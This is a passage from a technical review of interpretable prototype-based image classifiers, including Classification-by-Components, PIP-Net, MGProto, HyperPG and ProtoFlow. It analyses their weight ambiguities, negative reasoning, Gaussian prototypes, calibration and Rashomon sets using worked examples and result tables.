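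Saralajew and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately. Their revised model, which fixes each class's total evidence at 1, is more accurate than the original, but the gap shrinks to one percentage point or less when both models use a distance measure that tolerates small changes in a digit's shape. The original doesn't fix the total evidence with either measure, so how much this harms accuracy must depend on the rest of the model.

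## The revised probabilistic classifier and its remaining ambiguity

In the original Classification-by-Components, the indefinite probability controls how much a component counts for a class, and so does the share of 1/K that the probability tree gives every component. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the model's free scale to this duplication. Their revision, published in the AAAI proceedings in April 2025, drops the indefinite probability. Instead, each class learns its own prior for every component, and a class's priors must add up to 1.

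Just deleting the indefinite probability would also have fixed the scale, but every component would then count equally for every class. A learned prior shared by all classes wouldn't work either, because a part can matter to one class and not to another.

### Weights that add up to 1

As before, each component also has a requiredness r, the probability that it must be present, and a detection probability d. If b is its prior, the output for a class is

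output = Σₖ bₖ × [rₖ × dₖ + (1 − rₖ) × (1 − dₖ)]

The term in square brackets measures how well the image agrees with the class's plan for one component. The output is the average agreement, weighted by the priors.

For the digit 1 again, suppose the vertical bar has b = 0.6 and r = 1, and the loop has b = 0.4 and r = 0.1. The optional bottom stroke has b = 0, which is how the revised model can represent a part that doesn't matter. If the model detects the bar with probability 0.9 and the loop with probability 0.2, the agreement is 0.9 for the bar and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 for the loop. The output is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.74, or about 0.84. Even with perfect detection, the output would be only 0.96, because the loop's r is 0.1 rather than 0, which leaves some probability that a 1 should have a loop.

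The output is a weighted average of agreement across components, so it reaches 1 only if every component with any weight agrees completely. Agreement always lies between d and 1 − d, where d is the probability that the model assigns to the part being present. It can therefore be 1 only if d is 0 or 1 and the plan requires the matching absence or presence with probability 1. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the output can never be more decisive than the detection.

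The revised head can represent exactly the same classifiers as the original. Dividing the reasoning probabilities of any class in the original model by their total gives a class in the revised model with the same output for every image, and the conversion also works in the other direction. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from better training. The revision does correct the numbers shown with the output. The two-component class that reached an output of 1 with reasoning probabilities of 0.01 still reaches 1 after the conversion, but its priors are now 0.5 and 0.5, so a user no longer reads that each part has a 99 per cent chance of not mattering.

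### Evidence from a beak that isn't there

The revised model keeps the original's negative reasoning. Saralajew and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a vermilion flycatcher, a small red bird that looks something like a cardinal. PIP-Net recognised the flycatcher from regions with similar colours. The revised model used the presence of a component for pointed, streamlined beaks of any species, and the absence of the cardinal's broad beak, as evidence for the flycatcher.

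Suppose the flycatcher's only components are the pointed beak, with a prior of 0.6 and a requiredness of 1, and the broad beak, with a prior of 0.4 and a requiredness of 0. A photograph of a flycatcher might have detection probabilities of 0.9 for the pointed beak and 0.1 for the broad one, which gives an output of 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9. A photograph of a cardinal might have 0.2 and 0.9, which gives 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16.

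If a branch hides the cardinal's beak, the model detects neither kind of beak, and the flycatcher's output rises from 0.16 to 0.4 because the formula treats a hidden part as a missing one. Absence is also hard to show to a user. A heat map can try to mark where a present part is, but a missing part has no location to mark. The model's evidence that a part is missing is that it found no good match at any of the 676 grid positions.

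An absent part can also belong to the background. In another example, the revised model identified a cardinal partly because the background contained no water. Cardinals in the collection usually appear away from the coast, so the absence of water is useful evidence for the test photographs, but a photograph of a cardinal beside a lake would lack that evidence. A user who saw only the matching head would not know that the lake affected the classification.

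Negative reasoning is easier to follow in a small model that Saralajew and colleagues trained on handwritten digits without a backbone, because its components are visible strokes and curves. The model learned two plans for the digit 7. The plan for the American 7 checks for the corner at the upper right and the absence of two circular shapes, which helps to exclude a 9. The plan for the European 7 checks for several strokes, including the crossbar, and the absence of curves.

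Other researchers avoid reasoning from absent parts. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* lists decisions based on the absence of prototypes as a shortcoming of earlier models, and Chen and colleagues thought that people don't naturally reason this way. Saralajew and colleagues reply by citing cognitive science research on how people draw rational conclusions from missing data. It is ordinary, for example, for a birdwatcher to rule out a cardinal because the beak is too narrow. The objection is stronger when an explanation lists dozens of absent parts, since most parts are absent from any given photograph.

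### Whether absence explains the accuracy

To compare the revised head with PIP-Net's, Saralajew and colleagues kept PIP-Net's backbone and softmax similarities and replaced only the classification head, which they trained with a different loss. They also trained a version of PIP-Net whose weights sum to 1 for each class, which makes it a revised model restricted to parts that are present. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each model labelled correctly.

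| Model | Backbone | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-tiny | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| Revised model | ConvNeXt-tiny | 87.8 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Revised model, presence only | ConvNeXt-tiny | 28.6 | 25.3 | 69.5 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet50 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| Revised model | ResNet50 | 83.3 | 92.7 | 90.1 |

Saralajew and colleagues also found the revised model more accurate than ProtoViT, the closest competitor in their comparison, which reached 85.8, 92.4 and 93.3 per cent. They attribute the gain to negative reasoning, because accuracy falls sharply without it.

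But PIP-Net has no negative reasoning in its head either, and it labels 84.3 per cent of the birds correctly with the same backbone. The version that scores 28.6 per cent differs from PIP-Net in that its weights must add up to 1. Its low score therefore shows that a head with this rule, trained in this way, does badly when it can't use absent parts as evidence, but not that absent parts account for the revised model's lead of 3.5 points over PIP-Net.

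A thought experiment in the paper's appendix helps explain why the rule matters. Two species share several parts, say three, and species A has one more part that species B lacks. If the classifier divides each species' weight equally among the parts that species should have, each part gets a quarter of the weight for A and a third for B. Saralajew and colleagues object that a missing shared part then counts against B more than against A. If the absence of the fourth part also counted as evidence for B, both species would have four pieces of evidence.

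A worse problem in this example is that a photograph of A contains all of B's parts, so both species score 1 and the model cannot distinguish them. Changing the weights of the parts doesn't help, because B scores 1 whenever all its parts are present. But if a quarter of B's weight is on the absence of the fourth part, B scores only 0.75 on a photograph of A.

PIP-Net can separate the two species without using absence, because its weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. If each of A's four parts has a weight of 1 and each of B's three parts has a weight of 1.2, a photograph of A scores 4 for A and 3.6 for B, while a photograph of B scores 3.6 for B and 3 for A. The uneven weights that Saralajew and colleagues criticise in PIP-Net can therefore separate species that the revised head separates by counting missing parts.

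A presence-only model with normalised weights can still be accurate if its species don't share prototypes. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) gives every species its own detector for each body part, so the heads of species A and B are different prototypes. One network processes shape and texture, another processes colour, and a species' score is the average over its parts. Training lowers the scores of B's detectors on photographs of A, which prevents the tie. The model labelled 81.5 per cent of the birds and 91.6 per cent of the cars correctly.

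The revised model's results with ResNet50 support the same conclusion. Saralajew and colleagues observe that this version, with 2,000 components instead of 768, rarely uses negative reasoning. They consider its predictions less reliable for that reason, but it still labels 83.3 per cent of the birds correctly, nearly three times as many as the presence-only version. Absent parts may be less necessary in the larger model because it has enough components for species to have their own.

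The training loss may also have contributed to the collapse. Nauta and colleagues warn that when class scores are small, a softmax gives all classes nearly the same probability, which makes training less effective. They designed PIP-Net's loss for scores that can grow, but no score in the presence-only version can exceed 1. If Saralajew and colleagues kept that loss for this version, the best possible scores for a bird would be 1 for the right species and 0 for the other 199. The loss would turn these scores into a probability of 2/201 for the right species, or about 1 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for a guess. For the 37 breeds of pets, the best possible probability would be about 5 per cent. This could explain the smaller collapse on pets, but so could having fewer look-alikes to separate.

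A presence-only head can also receive information about absent parts from its backbone. PIP-Net's similarities sum to 1 at each position, so a high score for a pointed beak already implies that no broad beak is in the same place. *What is Missing?* (2026) tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers by pasting small patches into images that strongly activate a neuron and measuring how far the activation fell. Its examples suggest that neurons use the absence of patterns from related species to make fine distinctions, such as recognising a Border collie. If PIP-Net's backbone does the same, its head also uses information about absence indirectly. But the presence-only version collapsed despite having the same kind of backbone, which is a further reason to suspect the weights and the training.

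To isolate the value of absence in the head, researchers would have to train models with and without it under the same loss, with both free and normalised weights. Saralajew and colleagues didn't run this comparison for birds, but their experiments with handwritten digits come closer to it.

### Handwritten digits and a guarantee

For MNIST, Saralajew and colleagues removed the backbone and compared each image directly with 20 learned pictures. The models in the table all use the same distance measure. The "Margin" loss requires the correct class to lead by a set amount, and the "Robust" loss requires the label to stay the same when the image changes. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers.

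| Model | Evidence | Weights | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function network | Positive or negative weights | Unconstrained | Cross-entropy | 92.2 |
| Revised model | Presence and absence | Add up to 1 | Margin | 87.4 |
| Original model | Presence and absence | Free scale | Margin | 81.8 |
| Presence-only network | Presence | Add up to 1 | Cross-entropy | 77.3 |
| Revised model | Presence and absence | Add up to 1 | Robust | 87.8 |
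| Presence-only network | Presence | Add up to 1 | Robust | 85.8 |

The revised model scores 5.6 points higher than the original. Both can represent the same classifiers, so the difference must come from which ones they learn in training. The revised model learned fewer duplicate pictures and made better use of the two plans per digit.

Saralajew and colleagues credit negative reasoning with the revised model's 10-point lead over the presence-only network. But the two models were trained with different losses, and the lead shrinks to 2 points when both use the robust loss. The appendix compares them under that loss in ten combinations of distance measure and settings. The revised model ranges from 2 points ahead to 0.7 points behind, and the presence-only network is slightly ahead in five combinations. On digits, most of the apparent benefit of negative reasoning therefore comes from the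 choice of loss. Negative reasoning might help more with birds, because many species differ by only one or two parts.

The choice of loss also complicates the interpretation of the 4.8-point gap between the revised model and the unconstrained network, which Saralajew and colleagues attribute to the interpretable head. When all the components share one setting for how quickly detection falls with distance, the revised model with the robust loss reaches 92.5 per cent and the unconstrained network reaches 91.9 per cent. With the right training method, an interpretable head may reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all.

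The robust loss comes from a guarantee that Saralajew and colleagues prove for models whose detection probability falls exponentially with distance. Moving an image by a distance e can change a detection probability by a factor of at most exp(e/σ), where σ sets how quickly detection falls. From this they calculate how far an image can move before its label could change. With presence-only evidence, the safe distance is at least

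(σ / 2) × ln(output of the predicted class / output of the runner-up)

Models that also use absence have a longer formula of the same kind. The guarantee covers few images. For changes of size 1, equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white, it covers 0.2 per cent of the digits for the revised model in the second row of the table and 15.2 per cent for the version with the robust loss. The figure is 32.3 per cent for an older prototype classifier with a winner-takes-all rule.

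If the model has a backbone, the guarantee bounds how far the latent representation can move, not how much the pixels can change. It doesn't cover the bird model because that model uses PIP-Net's softmax similarities. Saralajew and colleagues tried exponential detection on top of a deep backbone but couldn't train it reliably.

### One classifier, several sets of priors

Fixing the total at 1 removes the free scale, but a different ambiguity remains. Each component has a presence weight, b × r, and an absence weight, b × (1 − r). Training adjusts these two sets of weights directly. Regrouping the formula gives

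output = Σₖ (presence weightₖ − absence weightₖ) × dₖ + sum of all absence weights

Saralajew and colleagues use this form to show that their model is a radial basis function network. But in this form, the output depends on the difference between a component's two weights, whereas the prior is their sum, so different priors can give the same output.

The table gives three versions of a flycatcher class with two components. In each cell, the first number is for the pointed beak and the second is for the broad beak. The last column gives the points that each beak adds when the model assigns a probability of 1 to the pointed beak being present and 0 to the broad beak being present.

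| Version | Presence weights | Absence weights | Priors | Points in a clear photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 |

All the weights in each row add up to 1, as the revised model requires. In the first version, the differences are 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the absence weights total 0.4. The other two versions have the same differences and the same total, so all three compute

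output = 0.4 × d₁ − 0.2 × d₂ + 0.4

for every possible image. They are the same classifier. Yet someone who reads the priors of the first version would conclude that the pointed beak matters more, and someone who reads those of the second would conclude that the broad beak does. Covering the pointed beak lowers the output by 0.4 in all three versions, and adding a broad beak lowers it by 0.2.

The ambiguity arises because a component can have both presence and absence weights. If both include an amount t, these amounts add t × d + t × (1 − d) = t to the output, whatever the image shows. Training can move this shared weight from one component to another without changing the output. Even an irrelevant component can therefore have the largest prior. For example, a component with a presence weight of 0.3 and an absence weight of 0.3 has a prior of 0.6 but no influence on the classification.

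This also brings back the problem with irrelevant parts that the indefinite probability was supposed to solve. In the revised model, an irrelevant part can have a prior of 0, but training does not necessarily produce that value, because the loss depends only on the outputs and is therefore identical for any two versions of the same classifier.

In Appendix C, Saralajew and colleagues come close to describing this ambiguity. They show that if r is ½ for every component, the output is ½ regardless of what the model detects and what its priors are, so all of the weight is idle. They interpret this case as uncertainty about what the class requires, and note that the network could in theory give a constant output, though they have never seen this happen. They don't consider classes in which only some of the weight is idle, and their main text describes the interpretability of the weights as "guaranteed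 by the relation to the probability events". That relation does give each weight a meaning within the probability tree, but different weights can describe the same classifier, so the weights are not a unique account of how it behaves.

How much this matters depends on how much idle weight a trained model has. If every component counts only by its presence or only by its absence, none of the weight is idle and the priors are unique. Appendix C gives some reason to expect this, because an output of 1 requires r to be exactly 0 or 1 for every component that counts. But training on birds puts no further pressure on the model once the correct species leads by 0.025, and a class can reach that lead with plenty of idle weight. Saralajew and colleagues also report that some of their trained models lacked such clear-cut reasoning.

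A developer can use a class's outputs to bound the ambiguity. If the class's idle presence weights total m, its idle absence weights do too, and its output always lies between m and 1 − m. A class that scores 0.95 on some photograph therefore has an m of at most 0.05, so no prior can differ by more than 0.1 between versions. In the flycatcher example, the highest possible output is 0.8 and m is 0.2, so the prior for the pointed beak could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

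Saralajew and colleagues used the priors to test whether related birds share components. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the black-footed albatross's priors and those of three other species. It was 1.1 for the Laysan albatross, 4.4 for the least auklet and 5.1 for the crested auklet, which fits how closely the species are related. This divergence normally can't exceed 1, so the figures must be on some other scale. Moving idle weight between components could also change all three figures without changing any predictions. The pattern may well be real, but comparing the differences between presence and absence weights would be a safer test.

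Software could separate the idle weight before displaying anything, which would remove the ambiguity without retraining the model. All three versions of the flycatcher class would then have the same description: 0.4 for the presence of a pointed beak, 0.2 for the absence of a broad one, and 0.4 idle. Users should see the idle weight because it always adds half its size to the output, here 0.2, and can affect the label. A class whose weight is entirely idle scores 0.5 on every photograph, so it would rank above the correct species if that species scored 0.45.

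## Prototypes defined as probability distributions

Classification-by-Components uses probabilities to combine matches, but each component is a single point in latent space. Other models define a prototype as a probability distribution with a centre and a spread. A patch's similarity to the prototype is then the distribution's density at the patch's vector.

The spread of a distribution is supposed to supply information that a single point can't. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a blue jay prototype. A single point doesn't show whether the model is representing the bird's colour, its shape or the texture of its feathers. A distribution that allowed many shapes but only one shade of blue would suggest that colour was what mattered.

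In practice, users often see only the centre of each distribution. *A differentiable Gaussian Prototype Layer for explainable Segmentation* (2023) describes an early model that uses such distributions to label the regions of an image. The model treats the centre of each distribution as the prototype and displays the image patch closest to it.

### The nearer prototype can be the worse fit

Nearly all these models use Gaussian distributions, the familiar bell curves. In one dimension, the density at distance d from the centre is

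density = exp(−d² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

where σ is the spread. Suppose a narrow prototype is centred at 0 with a spread of 0.5, and a wide one is centred at 3 with a spread of 2. The table compares them at three points, with the narrow prototype first in each cell.

| Point | Distance | Distance in spreads | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9, 2.1 | 1.8, 1.05 | 0.158, 0.115 |
| 1.4 | 1.4, 1.6 | 2.8, 0.8 | 0.016, 0.145 |
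| −2 | 2, 5 | 4, 2.5 | 0.0003, 0.0088 |

The point at 1.4 is nearer to the centre of the narrow prototype, but its density is about nine times higher under the wide one. At −2, the density is 33 times higher under the wide prototype, even though the wide prototype's centre is on the far side of the narrow one's. A user who saw only pictures of the two centres would expect the narrow prototype to match better in both cases.

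The prototype the fewest spreads away is not always the most probable one either. The point at 0.9 is fewer spreads from the wide prototype, but the narrow one has the higher density there because its curve is taller. The "nearest", "least unusual" and "most probable" prototypes can therefore be different, so an explanation has to specify which criterion was used.

The height of the curve matters far more in latent space because it has many dimensions. With 64 dimensions, doubling a prototype's standard deviation in every direction divides its peak density by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Having many dimensions also makes the centre atypical. Density is highest there, but a random draw from a 64-dimensional Gaussian usually lies about eight standard deviations away, and fewer than one draw in 100,000 lies within five.

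### MGProto and the spread it gave up

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling for Interpretable Image Classification*, introduced MGProto, which gives each class ten Gaussian prototypes in a 64-dimensional latent space. Each prototype has a prior, and the priors for a class add up to 1. The model finds each prototype's highest density on a 14 by 14 grid and computes

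class density = Σₖ priorₖ × highest density of prototype k

The model then applies Bayes' theorem, treating all classes as equally common, so a class's probability is its density divided by the sum of the densities of all classes. Only a class's own prototypes contribute to its density, whereas in ProtoPNet the prototypes of other classes can also affect a class's score.

Training alternates between the backbone and the prototypes. The prototype step estimates how much of each stored patch vector to attribute to each Gaussian, then adjusts the Gaussians to fit, with an extra term that pushes the centres for a class apart. As in ProtoPNet, a final projection moves each centre onto a training patch, in this case the one with the highest density.

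The original model learned a separate spread for each prototype. To show what a spread covered, Wang and colleagues drew random points from one prototype's distribution and displayed the nearest training patch to each. The patches changed gradually in appearance as the points moved away from the centre. This shows more than a single crop, because a user can start to see which differences the prototype covers.

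The April 2025 version, retitled *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling for Interpretable and Trustworthy Image Recognition*, replaces the learned spreads with a constant variance of 1/(2π) in every direction. The density simplifies to exp(−πd²), which is 1 at the centre and falls with distance in the same way for every prototype. The nearest prototype therefore always has the highest density, but the density adds no information beyond the distance. The user sees each match's density multiplied by its prior, along with the total density for the photograph.

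The priors are easier to read than PIP-Net's unlimited weights, but this kind of weighted sum treats the prototypes as alternatives. With the constant spread, no density can exceed 1, so a missing wing with a prior of 0.1 lowers the class score by at most 0.1. The model does not require every part to match, although a list of matching parts might suggest that it does. When Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-prior prototype for each bird species in the original model, accuracy fell by one percentage point, from 81.1 to 80.1 per cent.

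With the same ResNet34 backbone, ProtoPNet labelled 72.4 per cent of the birds correctly and an ordinary network 76.0 per cent. MGProto reached 79.6 per cent without an additional loss that improves the backbone's features, so some of its lead came from that loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of giving each prototype a spread, since MGProto also changes the head and the training.

### Recognising that a photograph is unfamiliar

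Bayes' theorem only compares the classes a model knows. If a photograph has a density of 10⁻⁹ for one bird, 10⁻¹² for another and far less for the rest, the first bird gets a probability of 99.9 per cent even though none of them fits. MGProto therefore also checks the total density over all classes and rejects the photograph if the total is too low.

Wang and colleagues compared this check with PIP-Net's, using ResNet50 backbones. They set the thresholds so that each model accepted 95 per cent of photographs of the kind it was trained on. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar photographs that each model wrongly accepted.

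| Trained on | Unfamiliar photographs | PIP-Net | MGProto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Cars | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| Birds | Pets | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Cars | Birds | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Cars | Pets | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Pets | Birds | 12.9 | 8.8 |
| Pets | Cars | 0.9 | 0.02 |

MGProto does better than PIP-Net in five of the six cases and ties in the other. It also uses a single threshold, whereas PIP-Net needs one per class. This is the clearest practical gain from using densities. But a birdwatcher is more likely to photograph an unknown bird than a car, and a species that resembles the known ones would be harder to reject.

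Wang and colleagues also tested the explanations, using VGG19 backbones. MGProto scored 92.9 per cent and ProtoPNet 45.3 per cent for consistency, which measures whether a prototype keeps matching the same labelled body part. MGProto scored only 46.1 per cent and ProtoPNet 42.2 per cent for stability, which measures whether the match stays on the same part when noise is added to the photograph. MGProto's stability was 65.9 per cent at the start of training, so learning to classify birds made its matches less stable.

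Erasing the highlighted pixels also lowered the predicted class's probability faster in MGProto than in the five other prototype models tested. These results support the locations shown to users, but they don't establish whether the spread, prior or density helps anyone understand a decision. Wang and colleagues have not yet run a user study.

### A prototype shaped like a ring

Li and colleagues adapted Gaussian prototypes to models that compare directions in latent space. Their version, HyperPG, gives each prototype an anchor direction, a mean similarity μ and a spread σ. HyperPG computes the cosine between a patch and the anchor, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The patch's score is the density of that cosine under a Gaussian with mean μ and spread σ, cut off at −1 and 1.

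If μ is 1, the anchor gets the highest score. But μ is learned and can be lower, for example 0.8 with a σ of 0.1.

| Patch | Cosine with anchor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the anchor | 1 | 0.55 |
| 37 degrees away | 0.8 | 4.08 |
| 53 degrees away | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The best match is 37 degrees from the anchor, and a patch identical to the anchor scores no better than one 53 degrees away. In three dimensions, the highest-scoring directions form a ring around the anchor. Displaying the anchor as the typical case would therefore mislead the user, because the model scores it as a poor match.

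Displaying the patches with the highest scores would be more accurate, but those patches can be dissimilar. Two patches on opposite sides of this ring both get the highest possible score, yet they are 74 degrees apart, with a cosine of only 0.28, and each is much less similar to the other than to the anchor. "This looks like that" describes such a match poorly, because the patches share only their angle to a direction that neither closely resembles.

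Li and colleagues present the ring as a strength, because an ordinary prototype model would need infinitely many vectors to cover it. The means that the model learns determine how often the ring causes trouble. If they are all close to 1, the anchor is a reasonable picture of the prototype.

Li and colleagues also compared four kinds of prototype in the same basic ProtoPNet architecture. The table shows the percentage of test photographs each version labelled correctly, with an ordinary network for comparison.

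| Images and backbone | Ordinary network | Distance | Gaussian | Cosine | HyperPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, DenseNet121 | 75.5 | 33.6 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| Cars, ResNet50 | 85.2 | 36.2 | 73.0 | 79.6 | 79.0 |
| Flowers, ResNet50 | 90.0 | 15.0 | 74.8 | 85.5 | 87.8 |

The Gaussian prototypes are much more accurate than plain distance in the table, but the distance figures are suspiciously low. Soria and colleagues also trained both kinds for their study of sufficient explanations, and got 82.8 per cent on flowers with distance but only 72.8 with Gaussians. Distance also led by about two points on pets and birds. The low distance scores in the table therefore probably reflect the training set-up, and the two studies together give no reason to think that adding a spread in itself improves accuracy.

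The advantage of comparing directions seems better supported. On a transformer backbone, Gaussian prototypes classified 4.2 per cent of the birds correctly, cosine prototypes 69.2 per cent and HyperPG 72.9 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that transformers arrange their vectors roughly on a sphere, which suits cosine prototypes and HyperPG.

They found no clear difference in quality between the explanations from the different designs and concluded that HyperPG loses none of the usual interpretability. They based this on inspecting example pictures overlaid with the usual enlarged similarity map or with GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the regions with the most influence on a score. Both overlays mark regions of a photograph, so neither can show whether the best match was at the anchor or out on the ring. The designs highlighted similar regions of the test photographs but displayed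 different training examples beside them.

### Turning a distribution back into pictures

ProtoFlow, built by Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, can draw a prototype as an image instead of using a training patch to represent it. Its backbone is a normalizing flow, a network in which every step is reversible, so any vector in its latent space corresponds to exactly one image. *ProtoGMVAE* describes another model with Gaussian prototypes that can be turned back into images, but that model relies on a learned decoder, which is not an exact inverse.

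ProtoFlow's prototypes represent whole images. Each class has a set of Gaussians, and the model compares their weighted densities using Bayes' theorem, as MGProto does. The density of the image itself also includes a factor for how much the flow stretches or compresses space around it. This factor is the same for every class, so it cancels, and the classification depends only on the latent densities.

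A user can look at the image generated from a prototype's centre or at images generated from random points in its distribution. Carmichael and colleagues found that these can look completely different. They trained two models on CIFAR-10, one of them with an extra loss that encourages the same prediction for two altered copies of an image. The model trained with this loss produced good-looking images from the centres but noise from the random points. The other model produced blurry, uninformative images from the centres, although its random samples resembled the right kind of object.

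Both views are exact because the flow inverts without error. Someone who saw only the centres would conclude that the first model had learned clear concepts and the second had not. Seeing only the samples would lead to the opposite conclusion. Carmichael and colleagues take this as evidence of "just how misleading a single point can be". They also found that the second model places real images closer to the centres, which may explain why its samples look more realistic.

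For the first model, they therefore drew samples from a truncated distribution, which leaves out points far from the centre. These samples look better but show only part of the distribution the classifier uses. A display of samples needs a note of how much it leaves out, as does a short list of prototypes.

Explanations of parts of an image remain approximate. ProtoFlow pastes one patch of the photograph into the average of all training images, computes the prototype's density for the result, and repeats this across the photograph to build a heat map. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that this is a post-hoc method. They tested the map as with PixPNet, by starting from random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels, and the density rose much faster in the map's order than in a random order. The same test showed that pure random noise already has a high density. An image can therefore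 have a high density under a prototype without looking anything like the class, and the check that works for MGProto may not work for every model with densities.

### Almost certain and often wrong

Carmichael and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match its actual accuracy. A model that assigns 80 per cent probability to its chosen labels should be right 80 per cent of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and accuracy, given here in percentage points.

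| Images | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 8.3 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8 | 29.2 | 99.0 |
| Flowers | 59.8 | 14.1 | 73.9 |
| Pets | 53.6 | 45.9 | 99.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy compares well with 84.9 per cent for ProtoPNet. Carmichael and colleagues describe the calibration error as relatively low on all five collections, but that can't be right for pets or CIFAR-100. If the error comes from overconfidence, the last column is the average probability that the model gave to its own labels. For pets, that average would be above 99 per cent, although almost half of the labels were wrong.

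Densities in many dimensions easily produce such extreme probabilities. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and the model multiplies the densities for each dimension of the latent space. If one class fits each of 12,288 dimensions just 0.1 per cent better than another, the odds in its favour are more than 200,000 to one. A tiny error in every dimension can have the same effect, so the class probability can be wrong even though it follows correctly from the densities.

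### What the numbers mean to a user

A density can exceed 1, as HyperPG's score of 4.08 does, and its value depends on the units, so it is not a probability and can't be read as the chance that a part is present. If people's heights have a spread of 8 centimetres, the density at the average height is about 0.05 when heights are measured in centimetres and about 5 when they are measured in metres. MGProto's constant spread keeps its scores between 0 and 1, but they still aren't probabilities.

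The probability that a patch shows a wing also depends on how common wings are and how well the patch fits everything else. If a patch has a density of 0.145 under the wing prototype and 0.5 under a distribution for all other patches, and one patch in 49 shows a wing, the probability that this patch shows a wing is 0.145 / (0.145 + 48 × 0.5), or about 0.6 per cent. MGProto has no distribution for all other patches, so its score for a wing match can't be converted into this probability.

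Uncertainty about the class is also different from uncertainty about the reason. Suppose two prototypes of one class have weighted densities of 0.40 and 0.39 in ProtoFlow, and all other classes together have 0.01. The class gets a probability of almost 99 per cent, but the first prototype accounts for only 51 per cent of that class's density. A display of the most likely prototype would show the first one, and a slight change to the image could replace it with the second without changing the label. When Carmichael and colleagues added noise to images, the most likely prototype stayed the same in 88 to 99.5 per cent of cases, depending on the collection.

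The reverse can also happen. If the two prototypes belonged to different classes, the classes would be almost equally likely, but each would have one clear prototype supporting it. A user needs both numbers, and ProtoFlow could supply them, since each image is supposed to come from just one of its prototypes. The same calculation would be harder to interpret in MGProto because a photograph can contain both a head and a wing. If each contributes half of the class density, that doesn't indicate uncertainty about which one is present.

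## Equally accurate classifiers that give different reasons

Most of the conflicts so far are between explanations of a single trained model. But training could usually have produced a different model that is just as accurate and gives other reasons for the same labels. Leo Breiman described this in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of one murder. In one of his examples, reproduced in the lecture slides *two cultures*, the task is to choose the best five of 30 variables for a linear formula. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and Breiman found three whose squared errors were within 1 per cent of each other. No variable appears in all three formulas, and the only one that appears in two has a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other.

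A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss is no higher than a chosen limit θ:

Rashomon set = { models f of the given kind : loss(f) ≤ θ }

The limit is usually a little above the lowest loss among the models. Raising the limit can only add models to the set.

### Four pairs of weights, one score

Suppose a class has a wing prototype and a head prototype that always have the same activation. Only the sum of their weights then affects the score, so every way of splitting that sum fits the training data equally well. The table shows four pairs of weights for a photograph in which both activations are 4. The last two columns give the score if someone covers one part and its activation falls to 0.

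| Weights (wing, head) | Contributions | Score | Wing covered | Head covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, −2 | 12, −8 | 4 | −8 | 12 |

A user would learn from the first row that the wing determined the score, from the second that the head did, and from the third that both counted equally. The fourth row suggests that the head is evidence against the class.

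If the two activations were equal for every possible image, the four rows would describe the same classifier, like the equivalent priors in the revised probabilistic model. But the training loss depends only on the training photographs. If the activations are equal only on those photographs, the rows describe four different classifiers, which would give different outputs for a photograph of a bird with a hidden wing.

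Developers can break the tie by penalizing large weights. Penalizing the squares of the weights would favor the third row, because 0.5² + 0.5² is the smallest of the four sums. This preference comes from the penalty rather than from any evidence about birds.

Trained models do contain near-duplicate prototypes. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) show a ProtoPNet in which six of a species' ten prototypes highlight nearly the same wing pattern. The car-prototype model in the next section also has redundant prototypes. Lin and Wright score diversity from 0 to 1, with lower scores when prototypes overlap on the same body part or concentrate on a few parts. Their own model compares each of a class's ten prototypes with a separate output of an attention layer, and penalises matches on the background. It scored 0.427 for diversity, compared with 0.152 for ProtoPNet, and its accuracy on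 birds was 81.7 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent.

The diversity score measures where prototypes match in an image. Their weights are interchangeable when the prototypes activate on the same photographs, even if they match in different places. For example, a goldfinch's head and wing are in different places, but most photographs of goldfinches show both and most photographs of other species show neither. A head prototype and a wing prototype could get a perfect diversity score and still be able to replace each other in the sum.

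### An ellipsoid of good heads

ProtoPNet's full Rashomon set is far too large to compute, because it includes every combination of backbone and prototypes that is about as accurate as the best one. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, compute part of it with a method called Proto-RSet.

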